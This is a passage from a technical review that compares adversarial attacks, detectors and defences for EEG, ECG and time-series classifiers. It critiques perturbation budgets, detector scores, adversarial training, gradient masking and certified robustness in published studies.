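The FGSM perturbations were 8 to 19 times as large as the Carlini-Wagner ones. Chen and Wu call the ranking intuitive because FGSM takes a single step, PGD is more sophisticated and can find smaller perturbations, and the Carlini-Wagner attack repeatedly optimises for a small perturbation.

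The FGSM norms, however, depend only on the budget ε and the size of the trial. Changing every value of a feedback trial (56 channels of 260 samples) by ε = 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 0.1 × √14,560 = 12.07. For an imagined-movement trial (22 channels of 256 samples), the norm is 0.1 × √5,632 = 7.50. Every FGSM norm in the table is within 2% of the corresponding value. Doubling ε to 0.2 would have doubled the norms without making the networks any harder to fool.

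PGD's objective has no penalty on perturbation size either. Thirty steps of 0.01 can move a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. The slightly smaller norms probably come from values that ended short of the limit because their gradient changed sign along the way.

In the four-sample example, FGSM with ε = 1 likewise produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2, ten times the Carlini-Wagner norm of 0.2, although FGSM could have succeeded with a norm of 0.222. Chen and Wu's comparison shows that their Carlini-Wagner perturbations were much smaller than a budget of 0.1 allows, but not how small a successful FGSM perturbation could have been.

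A later study of the same imagined-movement recordings suggests that Chen and Wu's perturbation budget could have been far smaller. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked EEGNet with budgets from 0.001 to 0.01. At ε = 0.005, a twentieth of Chen and Wu's budget, PGD reduced accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8%. FGSM was almost as effective, trailing PGD by 0.06 percentage points at the smallest budget and 0.93 at the largest. FGSM at ε = 0.005 therefore made more than half of EEGNet's correct predictions wrong.

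On one of Chen and Wu's imagined-movement trials, an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.005 would have an L2 norm of 0.38, close to their average of 0.39 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on EEGNet. This comparison understates the perturbation FGSM would need, because Rehman and Shafique's trials have 4.4 times as many values, and a given ε has a larger effect on a longer trial. If Chen and Wu's shorter trials needed an ε 4.4 times as large, the norm would be about 1.65, or about four times the Carlini-Wagner average.

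The estimate is rough because the two studies also trained their networks differently, and because an average over all trials gives more weight to the hard ones than the point at which half the labels change does. It still suggests that most of the 19-fold gap for EEGNet came from the choice of ε = 0.1.

### Five attacks on the UCR archive

Other studies compare how much each attack lowers accuracy rather than how large its perturbations are. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) tested five attacks against a multilayer perceptron, a convolutional network and a residual network on 71 data sets from the UCR archive. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, and the momentum iterative method, a form of BIM in which each step also follows the direction of earlier steps.

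They conclude that the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered performance most. Their results for the residual network over the 71 data sets average 82% accuracy without an attack, 36% under FGSM, 27% under PGD and 14% under Carlini-Wagner. In whole percentages, Carlini-Wagner gave the lowest accuracy on 43 data sets and tied for the lowest on 13, while another attack gave a lower accuracy on the other 15.

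The table shows the residual network's accuracy on seven of the data sets.

| Data set | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 88% | 69% | 50% | 13% |
| ECG5000 | 94% | 73% | 61% | 5% |
| ECGFiveDays | 98% | 33% | 4% | 3% |
| TwoLeadECG | 100% | 8% | 2% | 1% |
| ItalyPowerDemand | 97% | 87% | 86% | 7% |
| synthetic_control | 100% | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 50words | 67% | 8% | 10% | 13% |

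Tariq and colleagues probably did not match the perturbation budgets across attacks. They set ε = 0.1 for their L∞ attacks, but they give no limit for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which normally has none, and don't report the size of its perturbations.

The results for Italian electricity demand also point to a mismatch. In the example that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted, the label changed only once ε reached 0.3. PGD with a budget of 0.1 left the network 86% accurate, while the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to 7%. Any Carlini-Wagner perturbation that changed no sample by more than 0.1 was also allowed under PGD's budget, so either PGD missed nearly all of these or, more likely, the Carlini-Wagner attack made larger changes.

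On ECG200, the Carlini-Wagner attack seems to have changed almost every label the residual network assigned. The network mislabelled 12% of the series before the attack and classified 13% correctly after it. With only two classes, changing a wrong label makes it right, so changing every label would reduce accuracy from 88% to 12%. Most of the other two-class data sets show the same pattern, as expected from an attack that doesn't limit the size of the perturbation.

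Where a budget of 0.1 was large enough, as on TwoLeadECG, the Carlini-Wagner attack had little or no advantage over PGD, and sometimes it did worse. The multilayer perceptron was 70% accurate on the cured-ham spectra, which have two classes, so changing every predicted label would have reduced accuracy to 30%. PGD reduced it to 34%, but the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced it only to 48%. Without a size limit, the Carlini-Wagner attack should have been able to change every label, so its search or its settings must have failed on some spectra.

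The figures for PGD and BIM are identical, including the standard deviations. Tariq and colleagues describe PGD as BIM with a random start and restarts, so they probably ran PGD without either. In effect, the comparison covers four attacks.

### What a fair comparison has to match

A comparison should use the same norm for both attacks. For L2, a researcher can make the fixed-budget attack step along the gradient instead of its sign, and scale the total change to length ε. In the four-sample example with ε = 0.2, this attack gives exactly the Carlini-Wagner solution. For L∞, the researcher can use the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

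A budget of 0.1 allows different amounts of change in different norms. When Tariq and colleagues attacked a detector of unusual sensor readings, L2 versions of FGSM and PGD had almost no effect. They suggest that L2 attacks are harder to optimise. If they kept the limit at 0.1, a simpler explanation is that the budget was too small, because an L2 norm of 0.1 spread evenly over 1,000 values changes each by only about 0.003.

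The comparison should then use the smallest perturbation each attack can find. FGSM needs little computation for this because the gradient at the original recording is the same for every ε. The researcher computes it once, then tests each ε with a single forward pass. Halving the range from 0 to 0.1 ten times narrows ε down to within 0.0001. A larger ε can occasionally restore the correct label, however, so it is safer to test a grid of values as well. PGD needs a new run for each ε.

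Carlini-Wagner and gradient-sign attacks can be compared on one graph by plotting the share of changed labels against the size of the perturbation. A single run of a Carlini-Wagner attack provides its whole curve. Wang and colleagues plotted such curves for their Wasserstein attack on ECGs, using several L∞ and Wasserstein limits.

A success rate with an average perturbation size is a weaker substitute. Li, Liang and colleagues report both for 128 UCR data sets, averaging the L2 norm over successful attacks only. They compare PGD with SWAP, an attack that tries to make the second most likely class the most likely. The table gives their results for one of five networks.

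| Attack | Success rate | Mean L2 of successful perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 51.3% | 0.697 |
| SWAP | 58.0% | 0.831 |
| SWAP with an L2 penalty | 40.2% | 0.262 |
| SWAP with a frequency penalty | 59.4% | 0.489 |

The version of the Carlini-Wagner attack with a frequency penalty has a higher success rate and a smaller average perturbation than PGD, but the other two versions can't be ranked against PGD. The version with an L2 penalty has the smallest average perturbation, perhaps partly because it succeeded only on the easier series. PGD may have fooled the network with equally small changes on those series and raised its average by also fooling it on harder ones.

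A fair comparison also requires both attacks to have equal computation and the same goal, targeted or untargeted. The simplest common unit of computation is the number of gradients per recording. A researcher could compare the two success curves after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 gradients, which would also show whether either attack was still improving when it stopped. Rehman and Shafique ran a similar check on PGD in a pilot test. Accuracy was 37.36% after 10, 20 and 50 steps, so they used 20.

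Their study also shows why papers should report accuracy without an attack alongside accuracy under attack. They tested six versions of EEGNet, some with small weights removed and some with lower numerical precision. The version with 70% of its weights removed had the highest accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.005, at 24.0%. But its accuracy without an attack was only 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes. Counting only recordings that a network labels correctly before the attack avoids mistaking a network that performs close to chance for a robust one.

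### Cost and settings

The table compares the computation in several set-ups.

| Attack | Gradients per recording | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | ε |
| PGD, as Chen and Wu ran it | 30 | ε, step size, number of steps |
| PGD, as Rehman and Shafique ran it | 100 (20 steps from each of five starting points) | The same, plus number of restarts |
| Carlini-Wagner, nine values of c and 1,000 steps each | 9,000 | κ, learning rate, number of steps, first c, number of values of c |
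| Carlini-Wagner, in the original comparison of loss functions | 200,000 | The same |

If one gradient takes 10 milliseconds to compute, FGSM takes 10 milliseconds per recording, Rehman and Shafique's PGD takes one second, and the 9,000-gradient Carlini-Wagner attack takes 90 seconds. Processed one at a time, the 6,081 ECGs that the network in *ECGadv* labelled correctly would take the Carlini-Wagner attack more than six days. A graphics processor can handle many recordings at once, which makes all three attacks faster.

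The difference is smaller if the purpose is to find the smallest perturbation, because PGD would then have to run at several budgets. Ten runs of 100 gradients each would require 1,000 gradients. The Carlini-Wagner attack would still require nine times as many, but it could stop before 1,000 steps for each c.

FGSM is popular largely because it needs little computation. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses it as the main gradient-based test partly because it takes about one forward and one backward pass. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues point out that FGSM can alter time series in real time, while BIM, which is more damaging, is slow. Testing with FGSM alone may therefore make a network look safer than it is, particularly at perturbation budgets where a linear approximation no longer holds.

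Having fewer settings also leaves less room for error. PGD can fail because its steps add up to less than the perturbation budget. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (2025), a study on the UCR archive, FGSM moves each sample by 0.1 in one step, while BIM and PGD move it by 0.0005 per step. Starting from the original series, BIM would need 200 steps to move a sample as far as FGSM does.

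The Carlini-Wagner attack is more sensitive to poor settings because c and the learning rate both depend on the signal's units and length. Searching for c partly solves this problem. Li, Liang and colleagues added an L2 penalty with a fixed weight to SWAP, which lowered the success rate from 58.0% to 40.2% on the network in the table but made almost no difference on a residual network (90.7% against 90.6%). A fixed weight that suits one network can stop the attack short of the decision boundary on another, as a c of 0.04 does in the four-sample example.

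The Carlini-Wagner attack does not require an ε, so whoever runs it can inspect the perturbations afterwards and judge whether they are small enough to matter.

### Use in adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacked examples to a network's training data so that it learns to classify them correctly. The network changes after every batch, so the developer has to keep generating new examples. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* uses 40-step PGD, which requires 40 gradient computations per attacked example. The Carlini-Wagner attack in the table requires 9,000, or 225 times as many.

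PGD also suits adversarial training better, because the training is meant to reduce the worst error the network makes within a fixed budget, and PGD searches for that error. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary, where the error is still mild. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) makes this contrast for images, noting that attacks that minimise L2 tend to leave an image close to the boundary, while L∞ attacks usually carry it well past.

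In the four-sample example, the cross-entropy is 0.31 for the original signal and 0.69 at the Carlini-Wagner solution. A gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.3 raises it to 1.87. Training on the gradient-sign example therefore penalises the network much more heavily than training on the Carlini-Wagner solution.

FGSM takes even less computation, but a network trained on its examples may learn to recognise them instead of becoming robust. In one of Chowdhury and Hossain's EEG tests, the attack reduced the accuracy of DeepConvNet, a standard network, from 47.7% to 6.2%. In a second set of tests, apparently after adversarial training, the same type of network was 99.4% accurate under FGSM with ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and Hossain don't report its accuracy on unaltered recordings after this training.

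The result is not a sign of robustness unless that accuracy had also risen to nearly 100%. An attacker can always leave a recording unchanged, so a competent attack never makes a network more accurate. FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the increases and decreases it adds to the signal can reveal that label to a network that has learned to recognize the pattern. Running PGD on the trained network would have been a simple check. Chowdhury and Hossain describe PGD but report results only for FGSM.

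### Faster minimum-norm attacks

Newer minimal-perturbation attacks avoid the slow search for c. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), from the 2019 paper that called the Carlini-Wagner attack too slow for training, keeps the perturbation's direction and length apart. At each step it does the following:

1. It moves δ along the gradient to find a more damaging direction.
2. It makes the length slightly smaller if the previous perturbation changed the label, and slightly larger if it didn't.
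3. It rescales δ to the new length.

In the four-sample example, the direction is right from the first step, so only the length has to change. If the length starts at 0.1 and changes by 5% at a time, it reaches 0.208 after 15 increases and the label changes. It then falls to 0.198, which is too short, and continues to oscillate around the true minimum of 0.2. The search takes about 20 gradients. According to Li, Wang and Wu, DDN won a 2018 competition on attacks against image classifiers.

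The fast minimum-norm attack uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. For the L2 norm, it divides the remaining lead by the length of the gradient, which in the example gives 1/5 = 0.2 in one step. For L∞, it divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, which gives 1/9. In a deep network the estimate is approximate, so the attack corrects it as it runs. Because it handles both norms the same way, it would be convenient for the comparisons attempted by Chen and Wu and by Tariq and colleagues.

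For testing defences on images, the most common standard is now a set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes it as widely adopted through RobustBench, a public ranking of defences. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy
- the same version of PGD with a loss based on logits
- the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for a small perturbation that reaches the decision boundary
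- the Square attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs

AutoAttack works with a fixed budget and counts a recording as vulnerable if any of its four attacks succeeds. It needs little tuning, but it measures accuracy at one ε rather than the smallest successful perturbation. *Beyond Accuracy* also repeats earlier criticisms that AutoAttack changes images enough to make the attack easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The dependence on resolution could matter for signals too, because a higher sampling rate gives the attacker more values to change.

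AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio loss reuses part of the Carlini-Wagner attack. Like an untargeted margin loss, it takes the gap between the logits of the correct class and the strongest wrong class, but it then divides this by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 3, 2, 0 and 0, the margin is 1 and the ratio is 1/3. If the network multiplies all its logits by 10, the margin becomes 10 but the ratio stays at 1/3. The ratio therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. That scale had caused earlier attacks on defensive distillation to fail.

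A two-class network has no third logit, so this ratio is undefined for a seizure detector or a classifier that separates normal heartbeats from abnormal ones. Anyone who uses AutoAttack on such a network has to replace the ratio, for example with the ordinary margin loss.

These methods have not fully replaced the Carlini-Wagner attack in image research. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), for example, uses it alongside AutoAttack.

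### What signal researchers use now

Signal research has been slower to adopt the newer attacks. *SAFE* (2026), an exception among recent EEG studies, tests brain-computer interfaces with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. It sets ε to 1%, 3% and 5% of the signal's standard deviation, which makes recordings with different amplitudes easier to compare.

Other recent work on EEG and ECG mostly uses only gradient-sign attacks. Rehman and Shafique used FGSM and PGD, as did Mohammadi and Zarei in their tests of seizure detectors. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) converts the ECG into a compact numerical code, applies PGD to the code and converts the result back, because changing the samples directly often gives waveforms that a heart could not produce.

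General time-series research covers a wider range of attacks. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* includes the Carlini-Wagner attack among its six tests. *ReLATE+* (2025) tries to identify the kind of attack used on a series and groups optimisation-based attacks separately from iterative ones. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports L2 and DTW distances alongside the success rate, which shows how large a change each attack needed.

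A limited search found no ECG or EEG study from 2025 or 2026 that uses DDN or the fast minimum-norm attack. One reason may be that signal researchers adopted both their methods and their perturbation budgets from image research. Jia and Liao criticize ECG work for this, saying it largely copies the practice of keeping changes too small to see. Rehman and Shafique show that researchers can still use PGD carefully by varying the budget, restarting the search and checking that it has converged. But their four budgets can't show the smallest perturbation that would change a particular recording's label.

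## Detection and defence

A defender can try to detect an adversarial perturbation and reject the recording, or build a classifier that labels the recording correctly anyway. Both approaches face different problems with small perturbations that leave the recording near the decision boundary than with large, fixed-budget ones.

In the four-sample example, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 50% after the Carlini-Wagner attack and 85% after a gradient-sign attack with ε = 0.3. The gradient-sign attack changes the signal more, which leaves more for a detector to find. Rejecting every low-confidence classification would catch the Carlini-Wagner attack, but it would also reject genuine borderline recordings.

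The smaller perturbation is easier to resist. If the defender moves the boundary 10% further away, a perturbation of length 0.2 no longer changes the label, while the gradient-sign perturbation still does. An attacker who repeats the search will find one of length 0.22, so the useful measure of such a defence is how much it lengthens the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Chen and Wu suggest combining detectors for large perturbations with hardened models for small ones.

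### Three detectors for EEG

Chen and Wu took three detectors from image research and tested them on the EEG attacks described in the previous section. All three examine the network's response to a recording, not the recording itself.

Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the network's answer varies when some of its neurons switch off at random, a technique known as dropout. The detector runs the same recording through the network T times and computes the variance of the outputs s₁ to s_T, whose average is s̄:

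BU = (1/T) Σ sᵢ·sᵢ − s̄·s̄

The result is 0 if a two-class network outputs (0.9, 0.1) every time, and 0.32 if it alternates between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how a recording's neighbours are spread around it. The detector finds the k nearest recordings in a batch, using the features in the network's last layer, and compares their distances r₁ to r_k:

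LID = −1 / ( (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_k) )

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. The second pattern is typical of a space with many dimensions, where most neighbours are about equally far away. The idea behind the detector is that an adversarial perturbation pushes a recording out of the narrow region that natural recordings occupy, which raises its LID.

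The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a recording's features f are from the nearest class average μ, allowing for the normal spread of the features:

M = min over classes c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within the classes. With a single feature, M is the square of the number of standard deviations from the nearest class average.

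Chen and Wu scored the detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of attacked recordings that a detector flags against the share of normal recordings it wrongly flags, as its threshold varies. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked recording a higher suspicion score than a random normal one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%.

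| Data set | Network | Uncertainty, FGSM | Uncertainty, Carlini-Wagner | LID, FGSM | LID, Carlini-Wagner | Mahalanobis, FGSM | Mahalanobis, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | EEGNet | 91.8% | 70.4% | 96.5% | 82.2% | 93.6% | 85.1% |
| Feedback | DeepCNN | 92.9% | 77.5% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Feedback | ShallowCNN | 99.7% | 74.9% | 92.6% | 91.0% | 67.1% | 92.0% |
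| Imagined movement | EEGNet | 67.5% | 55.8% | 92.0% | 71.7% | 92.0% | 69.4% |
| Imagined movement | DeepCNN | 72.6% | 63.1% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 63.7% | 81.8% |
| Imagined movement | ShallowCNN | 61.0% | 58.2% | 81.9% | 77.9% | 70.9% | 80.1% |

Chen and Wu conclude that Carlini-Wagner examples are harder to detect than FGSM examples, but this depends on the detector. If a defender could pick the best detector for each attack, Carlini-Wagner examples would be harder to detect in five of the six rows. Uncertainty scored lower on them in every row and LID in four, whereas the Mahalanobis distance scored higher on them in four. The FGSM perturbations were also 8 to 19 times as large, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of attack type from that of perturbation size. FGSM with a smaller budget might have been harder to detect too.

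A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so Chen and Wu also trained the detectors on FGSM examples and tested them on the other attacks. The detectors still worked well on PGD, but on Carlini-Wagner examples from the feedback data, the uncertainty detectors scored only 22.5% to 30.8%, far worse than guessing.

A score that low means the detector tends to rank normal recordings as more likely to have been attacked than those that were. Reversing its ranking would give 69% to 77%, almost exactly what the uncertainty detectors achieved when Chen and Wu trained them on Carlini-Wagner examples. Uncertainty therefore still separates attacked recordings from normal ones, but in the opposite direction. This is probably because large FGSM perturbations push a recording far into the wrong class, where the network's output is unusually stable. A detector trained on them learns to use stable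 output as a sign of attack, so it classifies recordings near the boundary as normal.

The other two detectors were less affected by the change of attack. Training on FGSM examples instead of Carlini-Wagner examples lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score by at most 1.6 percentage points and LID's by at most 9.2.

When the perturbations came from a substitute network, LID was the best detector in every test, with scores from 57% to 87%. These tests included perturbations that had failed to change the label, which probably made detection harder.

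A detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms when attacks are rare. If it flags 80% of attacked recordings and 20% of normal ones, and one recording in 1,000 has been attacked, only 0.4% of its alarms are genuine.

None of the attacks in these tests tried to evade the detectors. An attacker who knows how a detector works can look for perturbations it misses, so the scores are best-case results.

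### Adversarial training

Formally, the adversarial training described in the previous section looks for the network weights θ that minimise the worst loss within a budget:

minimise over θ: average of max J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao compared training on PGD examples with training on their own perturbations, which make an ECG look like a heart attack. An ordinary network was 4.1% robust against PGD. Training on PGD examples gave 90.2% robustness against the heart-attack perturbations, but training on those perturbations gave only 2.98% robustness against noise attacks. Training on a mixture of both also gave 90.2% robustness against the heart-attack perturbations, with 71.2% accuracy on unaltered recordings.

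The 90.2% result is ambiguous because a network could look robust in this test by ignoring the part of the trace that the perturbations raise. That part also rises in real heart attacks, so such a network could miss them. The study did not include a minimal-perturbation attack.

Adversarial training usually makes an EEG network less accurate on unaltered recordings, according to *Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025). The proposed remedy is to align the recordings, which reduces the differences between people's EEGs, before training on attacked examples. According to *SAFE*, this method improves accuracy both with and without an attack. *SAFE* also cites work that combined adversarial training with detection and made brain-computer interfaces more robust to black-box attacks.

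### Ensembles with different weaknesses

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks. If they all learned the same features, one perturbation can fool them all. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tried two ways to make ECG networks differ:

- Decorrelation adds a penalty during training when a linear formula can predict one network's last-layer features from another's.
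- Fourier partitioning filters the ECG so that each network receives different frequencies.

Decorrelation added about 10 minutes to nearly six hours of training per network, and partitioning added almost nothing.

The attacks on whole ensembles used PGD and the smoothed attack by Han and colleagues, but not a minimal-perturbation attack. The table gives results for PGD, with a budget of 50 input units on the single-lead PhysioNet recordings and 0.05 on the 12-lead CPSC2018 recordings.

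| Ensemble | Single-lead, no attack | Single-lead, PGD | 12-lead, no attack | 12-lead, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 2.8% | 80.3% | 13.5% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 15.1% | 79.7% | 13.3% |
| Decorrelated and partitioned | 85.6% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 8.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 53.3% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 34.0% |

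Only adversarial training kept accuracy above 50% under the single-lead attack, but it reduced accuracy on unattacked 12-lead recordings by more than 20 percentage points. Wiedeman and Wang suggest that the networks were too small to learn the more complex decision boundary that 12 leads require.

The decorrelated and partitioned ensemble's uncertainty was a better indicator of its mistakes. Wiedeman and Wang counted a result as desirable if the ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, and averaged the share of desirable results over all certainty thresholds. Under the single-lead PGD attack in the table, this ensemble scored 67.7%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary one and 57.2% for the adversarially trained one. It still mislabelled almost every attacked recording, but a hospital could send the uncertain ones to a doctor.

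Detection based on disagreement between networks may not work as well for perturbations that stop at the decision boundary, because it doesn't measure the uncertainty within each network's prediction. With two networks, the measure is highest when one gives "normal" a probability of 100% and the other gives "atrial fibrillation" 100%, and it is zero when both give each label 50%. Only a test with minimal perturbations could show which case is more common near the boundary.

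### Limiting how far features can move

Chen, Si and colleagues built their hardened ECG classifier by making two changes to a residual network. The first, channel suppression, acts on the network's internal feature channels, not the ECG leads. Attacks tend to activate feature channels that natural recordings rarely activate, so a small auxiliary classifier learns how much each channel matters for each class, and the network reduces the influence of the less important ones.

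The second change replaces the final classifier with layers of neurons that compute

u(z) = ‖z − w‖∞ + b

where z contains the features, and w and b are learned. If no feature moves by more than a, no output moves by more than a. This is a Lipschitz constraint with a constant of 1. If the best two classes differ by 1 at the output, an attacker has to move at least one feature by 0.5. The guarantee starts at the features, however. The residual layers before them have no such limit and can turn a small change to the ECG into a large change in the features.

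They trained the network on examples from ten-step PGD and tested it with FGSM, PGD, a momentum version of FGSM, the smoothed attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack. It is the only hardened model described here to be tested with an attack that nominally minimises the perturbation, although the size of the perturbations is unknown.

The main robustness score combines accuracy on unaltered recordings with average accuracy over a range of PGD budgets. On 12-lead recordings it was 83.0%, compared with 31.9% for an ordinary residual network with the same adversarial training. On single heartbeats it was 91.0%. The stated range of budgets for heartbeats extends to 0.3, but the reported accuracies give 91.0% only if the range stops at 0.1. Over the full range the score would be about 78%, because accuracy fell to 23.2% at the largest budget.

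### Separating the heartbeat from the background

The December 2025 model in *CPR*, also by Jia and Liao, uses separate parts of the network to encode the heartbeat's main waves, which a mask marks in each ECG, and the background. Training teaches the model to reconstruct the ECG from the two codes, keep the codes independent, and recover the same code for the waves when the background is replaced. The aim is a diagnosis that depends only on the waves.

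The table shows F1 scores on PTB-XL. The only attack was the smoothed one, so a minimal-perturbation attack was not among the tests.

| Method | No attack | Smoothed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.796 | 0.532 |
| Median filter before the network | 0.796 | 0.541 |
| Heartbeat and background separated | 0.793 | 0.632 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 |
| Adversarial training on the smoothed attack | 0.795 | 0.712 |

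The new model clearly beat the ordinary network, but adversarial training did better than both. Jia and Liao object to the amount of computation adversarial training requires, and it also had the advantage of training on the attack used in the test. On a second collection of ECGs, the new model scored 0.437 under attack, compared with 0.392 for the ordinary network.

A Carlini-Wagner attack would have been a good test of this design, because Chen and colleagues had found that most of their ECG perturbations fell between the waves, in the part that the model should ignore. Jia and Liao offer a proof that the model ignores this part, but the proof wrongly assumes that a loss measured only on the waves does not affect weights connected to the background. The loss does affect those weights, because they also influence how the model reconstructs the waves.

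### Gradient masking

A defence can defeat FGSM without moving the decision boundary. Suppose the system in the four-sample example rounds every sample to the nearest 0.01 before classifying the signal. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, FGSM changes nothing, and the network looks robust. But the perturbation (−0.16, 0.08, −0.08, 0.04) consists of whole steps of 0.01, so rounding preserves it and the signal still reaches the boundary.

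Some defences block attacks only by making the classifier's gradients hard to use, which is called gradient masking. In the best-known study of it, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The causes of masking included steps like rounding, random changes to the input, and very long chains of computation. Defensive distillation had failed for a related reason.

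They list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no size limit fails on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A Carlini-Wagner test adds the third check, which a fixed-budget attack cannot provide. When the attack succeeds, the size of the perturbation δ shows whether the decision boundary has moved. The attack's loss uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not stop it.

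But the Carlini-Wagner attack needs gradients too. In the rounding example, its margin loss also has a gradient of zero, so the search never leaves the original signal. When masking is less severe, the attack can return an unnecessarily large perturbation, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend designing attacks for each defence, for instance by using a smooth approximation of the step that blocks the gradient.

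The results of Chen, Si and colleagues on 12-lead recordings show several warning signs. Accuracy was 84.9% without an attack, 86.7% under FGSM with a budget of 0.01, and 84.9% under PGD with the same budget, but the momentum attack lowered it to 61.3%. PGD with ten times the budget lowered it only to 74.7%. Under the smoothed attack, accuracy rose slightly as the budget grew. The 60.9% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, discussed earlier, is another warning sign.

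PGD evidently missed many perturbations within its budget, so the robustness score of 83.0%, which depends on PGD, is too high. The distance neurons may partly explain this. Each neuron's output depends only on the feature with the largest difference, so its gradient is zero for all the others.

Chowdhury and Hossain's results are also suspicious. Their own network was 88.2% accurate on unaltered EEG, but in their second set of tests it scored 99.94% under FGSM with ε = 0.5. The network's inputs were spectrograms, pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time, with values from 0 to 1. If ε applied to those values, an attacker could turn every spectrogram into the same uniform grey picture. Any network would then give every recording the same label and, with four equally common classes, be right about at most a quarter of them, so an FGSM attack that left accuracy at 99.94% cannot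 have been close to the worst case.

Rehman and Shafique show how to check for masking, where a defence hides the gradients an attack needs. They attacked EEG networks whose numbers are rounded to eight bits. The eight-bit EEGNet was 22.6% accurate when attacked directly with PGD and 22.8% accurate under perturbations made on the full-precision version. If rounding had hidden useful gradients, the transferred perturbations should have done clearly more damage than the direct attack. Rehman and Shafique conclude that compressing a network in this way is not a defence.

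### What randomised smoothing certifies

Testing with attacks can never prove that no smaller perturbation exists. Randomised smoothing can, up to a certain distance. It classifies many copies of a recording, each with different Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p among the noisy copies, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

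R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and p must exceed one half. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives the procedure: a first set of noisy copies picks the label, and a second, larger set provides a cautious estimate of p. The certificate therefore holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

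In the four-sample example, noise with σ = 0.1 changes the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lead is 1, so the correct class wins in 97.7% of noisy copies, and the certified radius R is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, the same as the length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation. A Carlini-Wagner attack on the smoothed classifier gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes its output, and the certificate gives a lower bound. For a deep network, there is usually a gap between the two bounds.

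A robustness certificate guarantees that the predicted label stays the same under every attack within a given radius, including attacks designed to defeat the defence. It does not guarantee that the label is correct.

The radius R is often small for a long signal. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, R is only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, half the standard deviation of a normalised recording, R is about 1.9. That would cover perturbations the size of Chen and Wu's on EEG, which averaged 0.39 to 1.37, but not those from Lam and colleagues' boundary attack on 9,000-sample ECGs, which averaged 10.86. More noise would enlarge the radius only if the network could still recognise the recording.

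Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, found that ordinary randomised smoothing gives only modest protection on time series. They train one network on noisy series with randomly chosen time points set to zero, then classify a series by averaging the network's outputs over a few fixed patterns of missing points. This makes the votes more consistent, which raises the top class's probability p and enlarges the certified radius. On UCR data, the method outperformed a single model for both convolutional and attention-based networks, and often matched an ensemble of separately trained networks. They tested it against PGD with an L2 limit, not against a minimal-perturbation attack.

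Jia and Liao write that their ECG model matches the certified robustness of randomised smoothing, but it offers no certified guarantee. They compare F1 scores under one attack and report no certified radius. They consider smoothing too slow for live monitoring because it needs many passes through the network, while their model needs only one.

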